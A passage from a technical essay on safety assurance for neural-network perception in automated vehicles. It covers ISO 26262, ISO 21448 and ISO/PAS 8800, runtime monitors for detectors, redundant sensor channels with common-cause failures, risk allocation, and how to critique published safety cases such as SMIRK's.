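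A low rating under ISO 26262 can also let a perception component escape scrutiny. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module determines whether the car is on a suitable road. If it mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the car offers the function where it is unsafe. The paper gives this hazard the low rating of "quality management", but it still needs an assessment under ISO 21448 because people could be hurt and the driver may not be able to prevent it.

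They then follow ISO/PAS 8800 to derive nine requirements for the module. One is that the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds if the module's confidence falls below 0.80. Another requires at least 99% correct classifications and at most one error in ten hours. The module computes its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation counts as a classification, ten hours contain at least 180,000 classifications, and the 99% limit alone would allow at least 1,800 errors. The numbers are illustrative, and Abbaspour and colleagues report no test of the module. Still, the example shows how developers can write requirements for an opaque component that engineers can check without inspecting its weights, since all nine concern the module's sensors, maps, inputs and outputs. However, the 0.80 threshold is useful only if the confidence scores are reliable.

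### The revisions of ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026 and later abandoned its first proposals for two successor documents. On 7 October 2026, it registered ISO 8800-1, a new project that will define the vocabulary for a series of standards. The name no longer contains "PAS", which suggests that ISO plans to replace the specification with full standards. Registration is an early stage, so the 2024 document remains current. According to DIN, the German standards body, work began in June 2026 on two supporting reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

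The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. Its Part 10 went to ballot as a draft international standard on 14 October 2026. The ballot lasts 12 weeks, according to ISO, so voting should end in early January 2027. The 2018 edition applies until ISO publishes the new one. The draft of Part 8 still excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, so the new edition is unlikely to specify how well a pedestrian detector must work.

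### A readable monitor for an unreadable network

Engineers can also leave the network opaque and add a simpler component to check it. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe a way to generate such monitors from requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how values change over time. One of their examples is

G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) → F₍₀, ₀.₁₎(confidence > 0.8))

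G means "always" and F means "at some point within the interval", so the formula requires the network's confidence to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away. A program turns the formula into ordinary code, which engineers can check against the requirement.

Yang and Wang tested a monitor on a YOLO pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the network to give any pedestrian within 30 metres a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the network broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, low sun made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 consecutive images, and the monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared at close range.

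The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would cause far too many needless emergency stops.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian a statue. A simulator can apply this rule because it has the true label of each object, but a car on the road has no such labels. The monitor would also have nothing to track if the network never detected the person. To catch either kind of error, the car needs another source of information about what is in front of it.

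### Two channels and ASIL decomposition

A second sensor channel can provide that information, and ISO 26262 allows engineers to count it toward a safety requirement through ASIL decomposition. If two sufficiently independent elements can each fulfil the requirement alone, engineers may develop one or both to a lower level. For example, they can split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, or one at ASIL D and one that needs only quality management.

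The split into ASIL D and quality management suits an opaque network only if a simpler component, such as a radar program, can fulfil the whole ASIL D requirement by itself. The network then only improves performance. A simple radar program could plausibly fulfil "brake for any large obstacle within 10 metres". It is much less likely to fulfil "brake for pedestrians and nothing else", because recognising pedestrians was the reason for using a network.

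Decomposition also requires engineers to show that no single cause is likely to defeat both elements. Suppose a car brakes if either of two channels detects a pedestrian, and each channel misses 1 in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million encounters. Now suppose that a share β of each channel's misses comes from causes that defeat both, such as heavy spray. With p as the miss rate of each channel, the probability becomes

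βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide by chance. For β = 10%, the result is 0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.000101, about a hundred times the figure for independent failures.

| Share of each channel's misses with a shared cause | Pedestrians missed by both, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

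The second channel still helps in every row except the last, but the benefit depends on the rate of shared failures, which is very hard to measure. To show by testing alone that shared failures occur less than once in a million encounters, engineers would need about three million encounters without one. They can avoid this only if they have other reasons to believe the channels fail independently.

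The physical differences between a camera and a radar provide some of those reasons, but two camera networks may share weaknesses that engineers cannot find by inspecting the weights. An ASIL does not help with this calculation, because it sets no limit on how often a channel may fail to detect a person.

### Accidents and attacks in one analysis

An attacker might also fool two camera networks at once with a single printed patch, but SMIRK's safety case, like ISO 21448, does not cover attacks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* proposes analysing accidents and attacks together. It combines the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 with the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, and applies both to the five insufficiencies that Sämann and colleagues listed.

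The paper rates lack of robustness and lack of generalisation as high security risks in most of the scenarios, and lack of explainability as a medium one. In the explainability scenario, an attacker causes misclassifications that go unnoticed because engineers cannot trace the network's decisions. The paper suggests explanation methods and logging as remedies, with the safety goal that engineers can monitor and trace perception failures. It describes lack of explainability as not directly hazardous, which agrees with the earlier point that opacity hides flaws without causing them.

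These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. In practice, a joint analysis is useful mainly because it can expose conflicts between remedies. For example, adversarial training may help against patches but reduce accuracy in ordinary traffic.

### Where the network's target comes from

Developers using ISO/PAS 8800 start from safety requirements already assigned to the AI component. Werling and colleagues object that, for a car whose driver may look away, assigning those requirements is the hardest step, and this approach takes it for granted. They also criticise ISO 21448 for its vague guidance on dividing a vehicle's acceptable risk among its parts.

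A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a car may fail to brake for at most one pedestrian in 100 million encounters, and it brakes if either the camera network or its other sensors detect the person. Then

camera miss rate × share of those people whom the other sensors also miss ≤ 10⁻⁸

If the other sensors miss 1 in 1,000 of the people the camera network misses, the network can be allowed to miss 1 in 100,000. If they miss 1 in 10, perhaps because the same weather affects all the sensors, the network can be allowed to miss only 1 in 10 million. Engineers therefore cannot set the network's target until they know how the other sensors perform in the situations where the network fails.

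SMIRK's requirements did not come from such a calculation. Borg and colleagues say they adapted the 7% limit on missed pedestrians from earlier research. The safety case can show that the component meets this limit, but not that 7% is low enough for a real car.

By design, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle level, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 or a more specific standard such as ISO/TS 5083 for automated driving. This scope is reasonable for a document about AI components, but it leaves the complaint about ISO 21448 unresolved.

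Werling and colleagues propose their own method, in which engineers measure the uncertainty in each part of the system, simulate many randomly varied driving situations, and calculate which uncertainties affect the total risk most. BMW used this framework to develop its traffic-jam system and gain regulatory approval, so it is workable at least for slow motorway traffic. The paper describes BMW's own work, and its published examples use simplified numbers.

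The framework distinguishes between machine learning and other technology only where necessary, because most of its statistical methods work for both. This suggests that setting targets is hard mainly because sensors are uncertain and traffic varies, and that it would remain hard even if engineers could understand how the networks work. Opacity still adds to the difficulty because, as Werling and colleagues acknowledge, engineers must understand some aspects of the system well to identify the uncertainties in its parts and combine them correctly.

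### Persuasive cases and sound ones

A well-organised safety case can convince an assessor even if its conclusion is wrong. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that Goal Structuring Notation shows how an argument fits together but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Developers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. They may also show confirmation bias by looking mainly for evidence that supports release.

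SMIRK's safety case is well organized but contains a discrepancy that is easy to miss. Its requirements allow at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss. With the check for unfamiliar images, 2.3% did. The results table compares this figure with a limit of 3%, and Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements. Without the check, the figure was only 0.13%, but the detector exceeded its limit on false detections. Neither version meets all the requirements as written.

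Readers can find this discrepancy by comparing two tables and a sentence, without interpreting the network, because Borg and colleagues published the whole safety case. Publishing a safety case is therefore one way to answer the criticism, but carmakers have strong reasons not to do it. SMIRK's industrial partners were so wary of liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, even though the system runs only in a simulator.

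Another reply is Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that requires developers to record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. Developers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. A defeater for SMIRK might be that the check for unfamiliar images rejects people whose clothes are missing from the training data. To refute it, developers would have to examine the results for each figure separately, and the construction worker's results would have supported the defeater.

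*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at the University of Warwick and Wayve, adds a template to help developers miss fewer doubts. Developers use it to consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment in turn for each phase of development. The paper also lists open problems with Assurance 2.0, including how to measure confidence in a case and how to handle defeaters in practice.

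Assurance 2.0 aims for a case so strong that no credible new information would overturn it. An opaque network makes that very hard to achieve, because developers can refute only the doubts that occur to them. Whether clothing affects detection is an obvious question, but few people would think to ask whether a dark edge above someone's head makes the network miss him. A reviewer could find such a rule in readable code without having suspected it.

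Developers must also update the safety case when the network changes. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that even adapting a validated general-purpose network to a particular task makes the earlier validation obsolete. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore covers retraining, revalidation and reapproval after release.

If SMIRK's developers retrained the autoencoder to accept construction workers, they could keep the claims, requirements and test procedures, but they would need new results for the new weights, preferably from tests with pedestrian figures not used in the earlier work. All eight of the simulator's figures have already appeared in the training, test or verification data, so the developers would first have to create new ones.
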